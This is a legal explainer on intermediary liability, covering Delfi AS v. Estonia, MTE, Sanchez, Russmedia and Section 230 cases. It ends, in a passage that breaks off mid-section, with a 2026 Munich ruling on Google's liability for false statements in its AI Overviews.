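# Delfi AS v. Estonia and liability for AI-generated statements

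## What the Court decided in Delfi

*Case of Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015) is a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on whether a state may hold a news website liable for its readers' comments. Delfi AS ran one of the largest news portals in Estonia. Estonian courts had ordered it to pay €320 to a businessman whom readers had abused and threatened in comments under one of its articles, and the company complained that this breached its freedom of expression. On 16 June 2015 the Court's Grand Chamber found no breach, by fifteen votes to two. It was the Court's first ruling on a complaint of this kind. Human readers wrote all the comments at issue, which matters when lawyers try to apply the judgment to AI-generated text.

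### Publishers, intermediaries and the hosting exemption

A publisher is legally responsible for whatever it publishes, whoever wrote it. Delfi accepted this but argued that it was an intermediary for the comments. An intermediary is a service, such as a host, forum or search engine, that stores or passes on what other people say.

European Union law gives intermediaries a conditional protection. In 2006 the rule stood in Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under this hosting exemption, a company that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it as long as the company has no actual knowledge that the material is illegal and, where someone claims damages, knows of no facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it does know, it keeps the protection only by acting quickly to remove the material or block access to it. Article 15 of the Directive forbade states to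 impose a general duty to monitor. Many hosts meet these conditions through notice and take-down, a system in which the service removes content after someone reports it. (Section 230, the 1996 US provision that bars treating an online service as the publisher of content supplied by someone else, has no comparable knowledge condition.)

The hosting exemption covers only some of the websites that store other people's words. A recital to the Directive describes the protected activity as technical, automatic and passive, and the EU's Court of Justice turned that into a test. In *Google France* (2010) it asked whether the service had played a neutral role, without knowledge of or control over what it stored. In *L'Oréal* (2011) it held that an online marketplace takes an active role, and loses the exemption, when it helps sellers by optimising how their offers are presented or by promoting them.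 Even a neutral marketplace loses the exemption if it fails to act quickly once it is aware of facts from which a diligent operator should have realised that an offer was unlawful.

The exemption is now in Article 6 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022), an EU regulation. Its wording, as given in Prighter's web edition of the relevant chapter, *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, differs from the old Article 14 in little more than the phrase "illegal content". The Act has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. In a Stanford database entry titled *Digital Services Act*, Keller and Barata describe the Act as an overhaul that preserves key ideas and legal structures of the 2000 law. A dispute like Delfi's would therefore start from much the same rule today.

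### How the Court reviews a restriction on expression

The European Court of Human Rights, which sits in Strasbourg and is not part of the EU, decides whether states have complied with the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression and allows limited restrictions on it. The Court's registry sets out the order of review in its *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). The judges first establish that the state interfered with expression. They then ask whether the interference had a basis in law clear enough for a person to foresee the consequences, with legal advice if necessary, and whether it pursued one of the aims listed in Article 10, such as protecting the reputation or rights of others. Finally, they ask whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society", the question that decides most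 cases. This includes proportionality, which is whether the restriction goes further than its aim justifies.

When a state restricts expression to protect someone's reputation, two Convention rights conflict, because the Court interprets Article 8's protection of private life to include reputation. Freedom of expression and private life deserve equal respect. If national courts have weighed them using the Court's own criteria, the Court needs strong reasons to substitute its view for theirs. States therefore have some room to choose, called the margin of appreciation, and two states can reach different answers without either breaching the Convention.

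### The ferry article and its comments

On 24 January 2006 Delfi published an article titled "SLK Destroyed Planned Ice Road". Ice roads are public roads across the frozen sea that let Estonians drive to some islands in winter. SLK, the Saaremaa Shipping Company, ran public ferries between the mainland and some islands. The Estonian courts found the article balanced, and nobody claimed it was unlawful.

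The article drew 185 comments over two days, apparently well above the site's average. About twenty of them threatened or insulted L., the ferry company's sole or majority shareholder, whom the European Court of Human Rights identifies only by that initial. One reader told him to burn in his own ship and called him a "sick Jew". Another wanted him put "into the oven", and two proposed lynching. Others of the twenty or so comments were much milder. One was the word "rascal" in Russian, and in another a reader promised to hit somebody with a cake.

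Delfi's articles attracted about 10,000 comments a day, most under pseudonyms, and the software posted them without editing. Delfi did have safeguards. A word filter deleted comments that contained the stems of certain obscene words. Any reader could click a button to report a comment as *leim*, Estonian for an insulting or hateful message, and Delfi then removed it quickly. A victim could also write to the company directly. The site's rules prohibited threats, insults and incitement to violence, and included a disclaimer that Delfi did not edit comments and that authors were liable for their own.

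The abusive comments still stayed up for about six weeks. On 9 March 2006 L.'s lawyers asked Delfi to remove twenty of them and to pay 500,000 kroons, about €32,000. Delfi took the comments down that day, but two weeks later it refused to pay.

### From dismissal to publisher

L. sued, and in June 2007 the Harju County Court dismissed his claim. It held that the Information Society Services Act, the Estonian statute based on the e-Commerce Directive, excluded Delfi's liability because the company's role in running the comments section was essentially mechanical and passive. The Tallinn Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the case back. A year later the County Court applied the general law of obligations instead. It found that Delfi was itself the publisher of the comments and that the disclaimer did not relieve it of liability. It awarded L. 5,000 kroons (€320), a hundredth of what he had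 claimed.

The Court of Appeal upheld this in December 2008. The court held that Delfi had no duty to check comments before they appeared, but that having chosen not to, it needed another system to remove unlawful comments rapidly. It also held that Delfi could not in good faith leave victims to monitor the comments themselves.

Estonia's Supreme Court gave the final domestic ruling on 10 June 2009, basing it on Delfi's control over the comments and its profit from them. Delfi wrote the rules for the comments section and removed comments that broke them, while readers could not change or delete what they had posted. Delfi had this control even though it seldom used it. More comments also brought more visits, which increased advertising revenue. The judges therefore concluded that Delfi provided a content service, which the hosting exemption did not cover. They also concluded that the company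 and the commenters were both publishers, so L. could choose which to sue.

The judges conceded that nobody could reasonably expect a portal to edit comments before publication as a printed newspaper does. But these comments were plainly unlawful, without any need to check facts, so Delfi *should* have been aware of their unlawfulness. This is constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a party because it ought to have known. Delfi responded to the complaint the same day, which it could have cited in its defence under the hosting exemption, but under the publisher theory that response was six weeks late.

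### What the Grand Chamber did and did not examine

Delfi argued in Strasbourg that the Estonian courts had applied the wrong statute. The European Court of Human Rights declined to rule on that, since interpreting domestic law is primarily a task for national courts. It asked only whether Delfi could have foreseen the result. The majority thought it could, because Delfi was a professional publisher and had been warned. In September 2005, four months before the ferry article, a weekly newspaper had publicly complained about the abuse on Delfi's pages, and the Minister of Justice had answered that victims could sue. The two dissenting judges replied that "only divine legal counsel" could have predicted a publisher's liability for comments the company had not seen. They pointed out that a court in Cyprus was still unsure enough in 2013 to ask the EU's Court of Justice about the liability of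 news publishers online. *Delfi* does not settle whether a comments section falls within the hosting exemption, because the Strasbourg judges accepted the Estonian courts' answer without reviewing it.

In paragraphs 115 to 117, the Court also limited the case to a large, professionally managed, commercial news portal that published its own articles and invited readers to comment on them, where some readers then posted clearly unlawful speech. "Clearly unlawful" here means that no linguistic or legal analysis is needed to see that the speech is unlawful. The Court said that the case did not concern discussion forums or bulletin boards where users raise any topic without the manager's steering, social media platforms whose provider offers no content of its own, or a private person running a site or blog as a hobby.

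The judgment's limit to hate speech and incitement to violence is less firm than it looks. The Estonian courts had described the comments as insulting, degrading and threatening. The Grand Chamber went further and called most of them hate speech or incitement to violence, which Article 10 does not protect, and much of its reasoning depends on that label. The dissenters asked which comments it meant, and whether the remark that a good man lives long and a bad one "a day or two" advocates violence. The majority never specified which of the twenty comments fell into these categories, and the damages covered all of them, including the comments about a rascal and a cake as well as the one about an oven.

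### The four factors

The Grand Chamber used four factors to judge proportionality: the context of the comments, the liability of their authors, the measures the company took, and the consequences for the company. It adopted these from the seven-judge Chamber that had unanimously ruled against Delfi in 2013. The registry's Guide, which also draws on *MTE v. Hungary* (2016), adds the conduct of the injured person and the consequences for that person.

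On context, the Court gave particular weight to Delfi's type of business. Delfi wanted comments, advertised the number of comments on each article and earned money from the traffic. Only Delfi could remove a comment once it was posted. The Court agreed with the Estonian judges that Delfi's role went beyond that of a "passive, purely technical service provider".

The Court considered whether L. could have sued the commenters instead. Estonian procedure allowed victims to ask for the internet addresses behind comments and then for the subscribers' names. This sometimes identified the computer used, but sometimes failed for technical reasons. Delfi had no tools of its own for identifying commenters. The Court defended anonymity because it lets people speak without fear of reprisals, but held that it must sometimes yield to the rights of others. It also cited a 2006 Austrian case in which it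 had accepted that the risk of not recovering damages may fall on a media company, which is usually richer than the person who defamed the victim.

Most of the argument was about the company's own measures. The majority acknowledged that Delfi had not wholly neglected its duty to avoid harm, but its filter had missed blatant hatred and threats that contained no sophisticated metaphors or hidden meanings. The dissenters objected that nobody had heard expert evidence on the filter, or on what a good one could have done in 2006. They have a point, because a filter that looks for obscene stems would hardly have stopped the remark about the oven, which contains no obscenity. The majority would reply that this shows why Delfi needed something besides the filter, and the company did at times remove comments on its own initiative. Its representatives told the County Court that in cases like the April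 2007 riots in Tallinn, it had taken down between 5,000 and 10,000 comments a day.

The Court thought the €320 award could "by no means" be disproportionate for a company of Delfi's size. The money was compensation to L., although the Council of Europe's summary, the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment* (2015), calls it a fine. Lower courts in Estonia had since followed the Supreme Court in similar cases without awarding any money for non-pecuniary damage. In an opinion that no other judge joined, Judge Zupančič, a member of the majority, found the award far too small and thought it unacceptable for any mass medium to publish anonymous comments.

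### Paragraph 153: removal or prevention

The Estonian Supreme Court had said that Delfi should have prevented the publication of clearly unlawful comments and that, after publication, it had failed to remove them on its own initiative. The court did not say whether the failure to remove the comments was necessary for liability or only added to Delfi's fault. If the failure to prevent publication was enough, a portal would be liable as soon as a clearly unlawful comment appeared, however quickly the portal removed it.

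In paragraph 153 the Grand Chamber chose the milder reading because it saw nothing to suggest that the Estonian judges had meant to restrict Delfi's rights more than their aim required. It therefore proceeded "on the assumption" that Delfi could have avoided liability by removing the comments without delay after publication. It found that requiring this for hate speech and incitement to violence was not in principle disproportionate for a company with as much control over its comments as Delfi had.

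Four judges who voted with the majority, Raimondi, Karakaş, De Gaetano and Kjølbro, wrote separately that this reading was decisive. On the other reading, they said, the outcome "might have been different", because a duty to prevent would in practice force a portal to screen every comment before it appeared, which could be disproportionate. Had they dissented, Delfi would still have lost, eleven to six. But their opinion shows that approval of a duty to *remove* comments cannot be treated as approval of a duty to *prevent* them, a question the majority avoided.

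The four judges would have preferred an explicit rule. They wrote that a state may hold a portal like Delfi liable for clearly unlawful comments if it knew or ought to have known that readers had posted or would post them. Whether it ought to have known depends on factors such as the subject of the article, the portal's history, the number of comments and how long they stayed up. Failing to notice comments like these for six weeks, they wrote, "almost amounts to wilful ignorance". This is again a test of constructive knowledge, but the factors give some guidance on what a portal ought to have known, and the test covers future comments as well as existing ones.

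How much the distinction helps a portal is debatable. Paragraph 159 allows liability for failing to remove such comments without delay, "even without notice" from the victim or anyone else, so a company has to look for comments that nobody has reported. The milder reading gives the company some time to remove them, but the Court did not say how much. It found six weeks too long but did not decide whether a much shorter delay, such as six hours, would be.

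### The dissent and collateral censorship

Judges Sajó and Tsotsoria argued that if a portal must act without actual knowledge, it has to supervise its comments around the clock. They saw no real difference between this and strict liability, and predicted that portals would delete too much or close their comments sections.

The dissenters called this danger collateral censorship, a term from the American legal scholar Jack Balkin. It arises when the state holds one private party liable for another's speech and the first party has the power to block that speech. A portal that leaves up an unlawful comment may have to pay damages, but it loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful one, because the loss falls on the commenter, who gets no hearing. So the portal deletes when in doubt. The dissenters recalled that in the 1720s the authorities arrested the printer of the *Drapier's Letters* and his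 wife, while Jonathan Swift, the anonymous author, went on preaching undisturbed. They added that the overwhelming majority of Council of Europe states required actual knowledge before holding an intermediary liable.

In paragraphs 157 to 161, the majority reasoned that a large news portal's duty to limit hate speech and incitement "can by no means be equated to 'private censorship'", because people have many other places to make themselves heard. A large commercial portal can also monitor its own pages more easily than a potential victim can continuously monitor the internet, and hate speech against a group may have no individual victim to complain. The majority accepted that notice and take-down, with a rapid response, could in many cases balance everyone's rights, but held that a state could require more than this for hate speech and direct threats to a person's safety.

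Delfi told the Court that it would need "an army of highly trained moderators" or would have to shut its forums. But according to the Government, Delfi employed five moderators, and comments had risen from 190,000 a month in 2009 to 300,000 in 2013, most of them still anonymous.

Those figures show that the prediction about closing down was wrong, at least for this company. They are weaker evidence about collateral censorship, because a rising total does not show how many lawful comments the moderators removed. The Government put removals at 7 to 10% of all comments. The only breakdown comes from Delfi's own figures for August 2009, when moderators removed about 8%, mainly spam and irrelevant remarks, and defamatory comments made up less than 0.5% of the total. This looks more like routine moderation than removal out of fear of liability. But the breakdown covers one month at one large portal,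 in a country where the courts were awarding little or no damages. Higher awards, or comments whose lawfulness was harder to judge, would strengthen the incentive the dissenters described, and the majority's answer depends a good deal on the absence of both.

### Permission and obligation

The judgment permits a state to impose this kind of liability but does not itself impose any. Estonian courts awarded L. €320 under the Estonian law of obligations, and the European Court of Human Rights held only that the award did not violate Article 10. In paragraph 159, the Court wrote that the rights of others "may entitle" states to hold portals liable. A portal in another country is liable on this basis only if that country's law makes it so, and in the EU that law includes the hosting exemption.

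The four concurring judges wrote that states may "in certain circumstances" have an obligation to impose duties on portals to protect people's reputations. The dissenters feared that other states would have to copy Estonia, because people who felt defamed by comments could otherwise say that their rights lacked proper protection. Neither view is part of the holding. The majority said that liability for defamatory and other unlawful speech must in principle remain possible, as an effective remedy, but did not say that the remedy must be available against the portal. It recalled a Convention duty from *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), in which someone had placed a sexual advertisement in a child's name, but that duty concerned identifying the author. Damages from the service provider were not enough in that case, and Finland should have had a law that let the police find out who had posted the advertisement.

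## How other rulings and US law treat users' comments

In *Delfi*, the European Court of Human Rights permitted Estonia to hold one large portal liable for threats and abuse in users' comments. Less than eight months later, the court ruled against Hungary in *Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete and Index.hu Zrt v. Hungary* (2016), usually shortened to *MTE*. Hungary had applied a stricter rule to much milder comments.

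### MTE v. Hungary

Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete (MTE) is a non-profit association through which Hungarian internet content providers regulate themselves. The other applicant, Index.hu Zrt, owned one of the country's major news portals. On 5 February 2010 MTE published an opinion criticising two property websites owned by the same company. The sites carried advertisements free for thirty days and then began charging without telling the advertisers. They also refused to delete old advertisements and personal data until people had paid. Index republished the opinion.

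Readers of both sites commented under pseudonyms. One called the property websites "rubbish", and another called the company sly and said it had been chasing him for money for two years. A reader of Index told such people to "go and shit a hedgehog" and wished them dead. The company sued on 17 February without first asking either applicant to remove the comments, and both deleted them as soon as they learned of the lawsuit.

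The applicants lost in every Hungarian court, though for different reasons. The first court treated the comments as edited content, like readers' letters. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted that nobody had edited them but still held the website owners liable. It said that removing the comments affected only the amount of any compensation. It also held that Hungary's version of the e-Commerce Directive covered online trade in goods, not private remarks, so the hosting exemption did not apply. In June 2012 the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, agreed that by letting readers comment the applicants had assumed "objective liability" for anything unlawful the readers wrote. This is strict liability, which requires neither fault nor knowledge and begins when the comment appears. No court awarded damages, but fees and costs came to 116,000 forints (roughly €400) for each applicant, a little more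 than the damages in *Delfi*.

In Strasbourg, seven judges unanimously found a breach of Article 10. They left the national courts to interpret the hosting statute, as the Grand Chamber had in *Delfi*, and accepted that the applicants could have foreseen liability. They then applied the *Delfi* factors, almost all of which favoured the applicants. The comments concerned a matter of public interest, since the company's practices had led to consumer complaints and official proceedings. They were opinions, not false statements of fact, and their vulgar style was common enough online to reduce their impact. The Hungarian courts had never asked whether anyone could identify the commenters.

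Both applicants had disclaimers and a notice and take-down system, and Index also had moderators. The Hungarian courts had reasoned that anyone who allows unfiltered comments should expect some of them to be unlawful. The European Court of Human Rights said this required "excessive and impracticable forethought". It also gave a company's commercial reputation less weight than a person's reputation, because a person's dignity may be at stake. Although the Hungarian courts had awarded no damages, the Court still objected to their rulings because such liability could lead a portal to close its comments section. Above all, the national courts had not weighed the portals' freedom of expression against the company's reputation.

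### Whether hate speech explains the difference

The judges in *MTE* themselves distinguished the case from *Delfi* by the absence of hate speech. In paragraph 64 they wrote that the comments were offensive and vulgar but not clearly unlawful, and "certainly" not hate speech or incitement to violence. In paragraph 91 they repeated *Delfi*'s rule on removal without notice and added that this case involved no hate speech or direct threats. Judge Kūris wrote separately that this difference was decisive and that *MTE* did not depart from the *Delfi* principles. He warned portals not to use the judgment to shield themselves from liability. The lawyer Jonathan McCully (2016), writing in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, similarly described the judgment as an attempt to clarify *Delfi* while distinguishing it, but he asked whether the Court had gone far enough to protect speech.

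Kūris conceded that some readers might see *MTE* as a step back from *Delfi*, and there are good grounds for that view. The Grand Chamber found Delfi's safeguards insufficient, but much the same safeguards counted heavily in the Hungarian portals' favour in *MTE*. The Grand Chamber had treated a small award as a sign of proportionality, but the *MTE* judges said that the way portals become liable matters more than the sum. They also took seriously the prediction that portals would close their comments sections, which the *Delfi* majority had largely dismissed. The *MTE* bench included Sajó and Tsotsoria, the two *Delfi* dissenters, and parts of the reasoning resemble their dissent. But De Gaetano and Zupančič, who had voted against Delfi, also joined the judgment.

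The Estonian courts' award in *Delfi* covered even the mild comments about a rascal and a cake. Under *MTE*, such comments would probably not justify liability unless the portal had ignored a complaint. If *MTE* only applies *Delfi*, it applies a narrower version than the Estonian award seemed to support.

Hate speech also cannot be the whole explanation, because the two national rules were different. Hungary's rule would have made the applicants liable even if they had deleted the comments within a minute. In paragraph 153 of *Delfi*, the Grand Chamber avoided ruling on that kind of liability by assuming that the company would not have been liable if it had removed the comments promptly. *MTE* comes close to deciding that, for ordinary insults, a state may not hold a portal liable merely because the comment appeared, at least where its courts consider nothing else. Whether a state could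 do so for hate speech remains open.

A site can also avoid liability when the victim is a person rather than a company. In *Pihl v. Sweden* (2017), an anonymous commenter on a small association's blog called a man a drug user, and the association deleted the comment the day after he complained. Swedish courts refused to hold the association liable, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the man's complaint that they had failed to protect his private life. While *MTE* limits the liability a state may impose on a portal, *Pihl* concerned a state's duty to protect the victim, which required nothing more when a small site had promptly removed a mild comment.

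### Sanchez v. France

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights next applied the *Delfi* factors to a politician's Facebook account in *Sanchez v. France*. On 15 May 2023, it held by thirteen votes to four that France could fine the politician for comments other people had written.

In October 2011 Julien Sanchez, a local councillor standing for parliament for the Front National, posted an inoffensive joke about a political opponent's unfinished website on his public Facebook wall. About fifteen comments followed. One man, S.B., wrote that the opponent had turned Nîmes into Algiers, a place of drug dealers and prostitutes, and mentioned the opponent's partner, Leila T., by her first name. Another, L.R., wrote of "drug trafficking run by the muslims". The next day Leila T. confronted S.B. at his hairdressing salon. He deleted his comment and told Sanchez what had happened. Sanchez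 then asked his readers to be careful what they wrote, but he deleted nothing, and L.R.'s comments were still there six weeks later.

French courts convicted all three men of incitement to hatred or violence. They treated Sanchez as the "producer" of an online forum. A producer is criminally liable for a comment if he knew about it before it appeared or failed to delete it promptly after learning of it. An appeal court reduced Sanchez's fine from €4,000 to €3,000.

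*Delfi* expressly excluded social media, and the judges in Sanchez's case accepted that a Facebook wall was not comparable to a large commercial portal, but they still applied the same factors. The limits in paragraphs 115 to 117 of *Delfi* therefore describe the case before the Court and do not protect every other kind of site from liability. The judges took a stricter approach to Sanchez because he was a politician using the account to win votes and had run his party's internet strategy for seven years.

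In *Sanchez v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights said that everyone involved should share liability according to their situation. A little-known private person has fewer duties than a local politician, who has fewer than a national one. A company that creates a social network also has obligations. In *Delfi*, by contrast, one defendant paid because the victim could not easily reach the commenters. France had already identified and punished the commenters in Sanchez's case, and he was liable for his own failure to act.

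In paragraph 190 the judges added that some moderation after publication, or automatic filtering, "would be desirable" to find clearly unlawful comments quickly, even when no victim has complained. Lawyers could easily read too much into this, because the Court did not need a duty to search for unreported comments to reach its result. The French rule required knowledge, S.B. had told Sanchez about the trouble, and there were only about fifteen comments to read. The Court also said it would be excessive to expect Sanchez to act faster than S.B., who had deleted his own comment within 24 hours. In *Delfi* the Court had not indicated what deadline would be too short, although a large portal with paid moderators might have to act faster than one politician.

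*Sanchez* also makes it harder to tell which comments are "clearly unlawful". In *Delfi*, the comments could be recognized as such without linguistic or legal analysis, but in *Sanchez* the judges examined what the phrases implied together and how they would sound during a tense local election. The judges may have been right about the comments, but a filter or a hurried moderator could not easily have made the same assessment.

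None of the four dissenters argued that account holders should always be immune. Judge Ravarani would have upheld Sanchez's conviction for L.R.'s comments, but objected to punishing him for S.B.'s, which had disappeared within a day. Ravarani called the majority's argument that all the comments formed one dialogue "intellectual acrobatics". Judge Bošnjak agreed with him on this, and also thought nobody could have foreseen that a producer would be convicted alongside the authors. Judges Wojtyczek and Zünd found the French law too obscure for an ordinary Facebook user, and feared that account holders would censor comments to avoid prosecution.

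### Russmedia and checks before publication

The European Court of Human Rights had not yet required anyone to block a comment before it appeared. On 2 December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) imposed a similar duty on online marketplaces for advertisements containing sensitive personal data.

In August 2018, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian site owned by Russmedia Digital, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia deleted it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court ruled for Russmedia, finding that it was merely a host, and a further appeal led to the questions for the CJEU.

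The answer came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR places duties on a "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and gives special protection to sensitive data such as information about a person's sex life. According to Päivi Korpisaari, a professor of communication law in Helsinki, the judges held that even a false claim about someone's sex life is sensitive data (*The CJEU’s Russmedia Judgment*, 2026). They found Russmedia to be a joint controller with the anonymous advertiser because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, shaped how they appeared and claimed broad rights to reuse them.

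Before advertisements go online, a marketplace in this position must identify those that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It must also take security measures against unlawful copying, although it is not automatically liable for every copy.

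Russmedia relied on the hosting exemption and had removed the material within an hour of notice. This did not help, because its own duties as a data controller began before publication. The CJEU held that applying the exemption would "interfere with the GDPR regime" (paragraph 131, quoted by LexBlog). It did not decide whether Russmedia counted as a host. Although the case arose under the e-Commerce Directive, Korpisaari expects the same result under the Digital Services Act, which also leaves data protection law untouched.

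This is very close to the duty of prevention that the Grand Chamber avoided in paragraph 153 of *Delfi*, and that four of its judges thought might be disproportionate. The duty the CJEU imposed covers only some advertisements, but a marketplace can hardly find the sensitive ones without examining the others. Korpisaari denies that the ruling creates a general duty to monitor, but acknowledges a tension with the EU's ban on such duties. She also points out that, paradoxically, platforms may have to collect more identity data and restrict anonymous posting to protect privacy. *Russmedia* also imposes its duty throughout the EU, whereas *Delfi* only permits states to impose one.

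How far the Russmedia ruling extends is disputed. Lorna Woods, an emerita professor at Essex, notes that some people thought it reshaped online operators' obligations, while others doubted that its points generalise (Woods, 2025). There are substantial reasons to doubt that it applies to news comments. Russmedia's unusually broad terms may have influenced the finding that the company was a controller, and nobody raised the GDPR's exemption for journalism. If the reasoning did extend to a comments section, the comment that called L. a "sick Jew" might count as sensitive data, since the GDPR also protects information about ethnic origin and religion. A portal would then have had to stop the comment before it was published, regardless of how the Strasbourg court viewed the six weeks it stayed online.

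### Section 230 and liability after notice

Section 230(c)(1) prevents US courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A commenter fits this definition. A website that helped create or develop the comment also fits it, and loses the protection for that comment. This limit becomes important when software writes the text.

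The words "in part" could cover almost any website, so courts have had to limit them. In *Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court in California considered a flat-sharing site that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the site had helped to develop the answers, so Section 230 did not protect it against housing discrimination claims based on them. Section 230 did protect the site for what users wrote in an open comments box. The test was whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Delfi invited comments and earned money from them, but it did not ask for threats, so Section 230 would almost certainly have protected it.

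Congress passed Section 230 in response to court decisions that had penalised moderation. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Nguyen explained that services which voluntarily removed some offensive posts had become liable for the ones they missed, and so had a reason to remove nothing. Estonia's Supreme Court reasoned as those earlier courts had when it treated Delfi's power to delete comments as evidence that Delfi was a publisher. Under Section 230, a service does not become liable for other people's content by deciding to edit, remove or post it. The section also bars a legal duty to monitor that content, so it rules out a duty to search for unreported comments, which *Delfi* allows states to impose.

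In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a US court decided whether an online service could be liable for users' posts after receiving a complaint about them. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with them. He complained to AOL, which removed the first advertisement, but more appeared, and at one point he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for responding too slowly, refusing to publish a retraction and failing to screen for new posts.

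Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL only as a publisher. Under traditional defamation law, a distributor such as a bookshop is liable if it knows or should know that what it sells is defamatory, and AOL knew because he had told it. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that distributor liability is a form of publisher liability, so Section 230 barred his claim even after notice. The judges also thought that liability on notice would lead services to delete whatever anyone complained about, a problem called collateral censorship, because the services could not investigate every complaint and deletion would be safe. The court saw a notice as an easy way to silence other people. The Strasbourg judges in *MTE*, by contrast, regarded notice and take-down as a reasonable balance.

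Victims bear the consequences of that choice. Zeran said AOL's records were too poor to identify the author, so he had no one to sue for the posts. Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law, intellectual property and some sex-trafficking claims, but none covers ordinary defamation.

### A defence to liability

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, limited the procedural benefit of Section 230. Thousands of plaintiffs, including states and school districts, had sued Meta over the design of Facebook and Instagram, alleging among other things that the platforms encourage addictive behaviour. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but let others continue. Meta appealed without waiting for a final judgment.

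US courts allow that kind of appeal only in rare cases, such as when a trial would itself destroy the right a party is claiming. Meta argued that Section 230 gives a right not to be sued, citing a clause under which "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The judges read the clause as only giving the federal rule priority over state law. They held, as another federal appeals court had in 2016, that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit, and they dismissed the appeal. They admitted that their own earlier opinions had sometimes called it an immunity from suit, but said none had decided the question.

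The ruling does not make services liable for anything new, and a judge can still dismiss a claim at the start. But if the judge refuses, the company will usually have to litigate the whole case before it can appeal. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objected that the judges had disregarded their earlier language. The criticism has some force, since a small site that expects to win eventually may still delete a lawful comment to avoid paying for a trial. The effect would probably be small in a case like Delfi's, because claims over comments that readers plainly wrote themselves are the easiest to dismiss early.

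### Delfi's comments under each rule

The table applies these rules to the comments about L., which stayed up for six weeks until Delfi removed them on the day he complained. For *Delfi* and *MTE*, it shows the liability that a state may impose. The *MTE* rows are an inference, since that case involved different comments. The last row assumes that the comments are unlawful, which is doubtful for many of them because US law protects most insults.

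| Rule | Who is liable | From what moment | Whom L. can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delfi* | The commenters and Delfi | Commenters: when they post. Delfi: when it fails to remove clearly unlawful comments without delay, even without notice | The commenters or Delfi |
| *MTE*, for hate speech and direct threats | The commenters and Delfi | The same as under *Delfi* | The commenters or Delfi |
| *MTE*, for milder insults | The commenters | Commenters: when they post. Delfi: only if it had failed to act quickly on his complaint | The commenters |
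| Section 230 | The commenters | Commenters: when they post. Delfi: never, even after notice | The commenters, if he can identify them |

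## What courts have ruled on false statements by AI

Each comment abusing L. on Delfi's website had a human author, even if nobody could find that person. If AI output (text, images or other material that a generative AI system produces in response to a request) contains a false claim about someone, there may be no human author to sue. Courts in Germany and the United States have begun to decide whether such claims are the provider's own content, meaning that the law treats them as the provider's statements, and what a victim then has to prove.

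### The Munich judgment

On 28 May 2026 the Munich I Regional Court granted two publishers a preliminary injunction against Google in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its ordinary search results (LG München I, 2026).

One of the publishers runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other, a subsidiary of the first, mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 January 2026, a search for both terms produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. According to the overview, the business lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money they had already paid and kept changing its name. The overview also gave advice, including not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later,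 the same search produced a different text, about "Premium Gold" packages billed after telephone calls that many customers could not remember.

Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies. Both overviews linked to a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview later changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

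Google argued that it only ran a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information. German courts treat a search engine as an indirect "interferer" that doesn't have to act until someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google said the complaints had not revealed an obvious violation, because it could not know whether the publishers had links to the other companies. It also submitted online reviews in which customers complained about the publisher's subscriptions and service.

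The judges held that Google was a direct interferer, responsible for its own statement. They reasoned partly that the overview answered the query in its own words, sorted the alleged tricks under headings and gave advice, none of which came from the linked pages in that form. They put more weight on the claims that appeared in none of the search results, such as the connection with the other companies. They held Google responsible for the AI's results because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

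Germany's Federal Court of Justice had given search engines lighter duties because people cannot sensibly use the internet without search engines, and because operators cannot easily investigate claims on pages whose authors they do not know. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to Google's summaries, since links already make the internet usable without them and Google can compare a summary with its source pages without contacting anyone.

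The court also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious falsehood would therefore have nobody to sue. This is probably the court's best argument, because it holds even if Google has little control over any particular sentence.

The judgment is less clear about whether a provider is liable before anyone complains. The judges said one might consider requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice.

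### Checking the sources, the Digital Services Act and the order

Google also argued that the links show users where the information comes from, and that users know they should not trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a person who makes a false statement is normally liable even if readers could have disproved it. German courts already apply this rule to front-page headlines and online teasers that make sense without the full article. The overview was complete in itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

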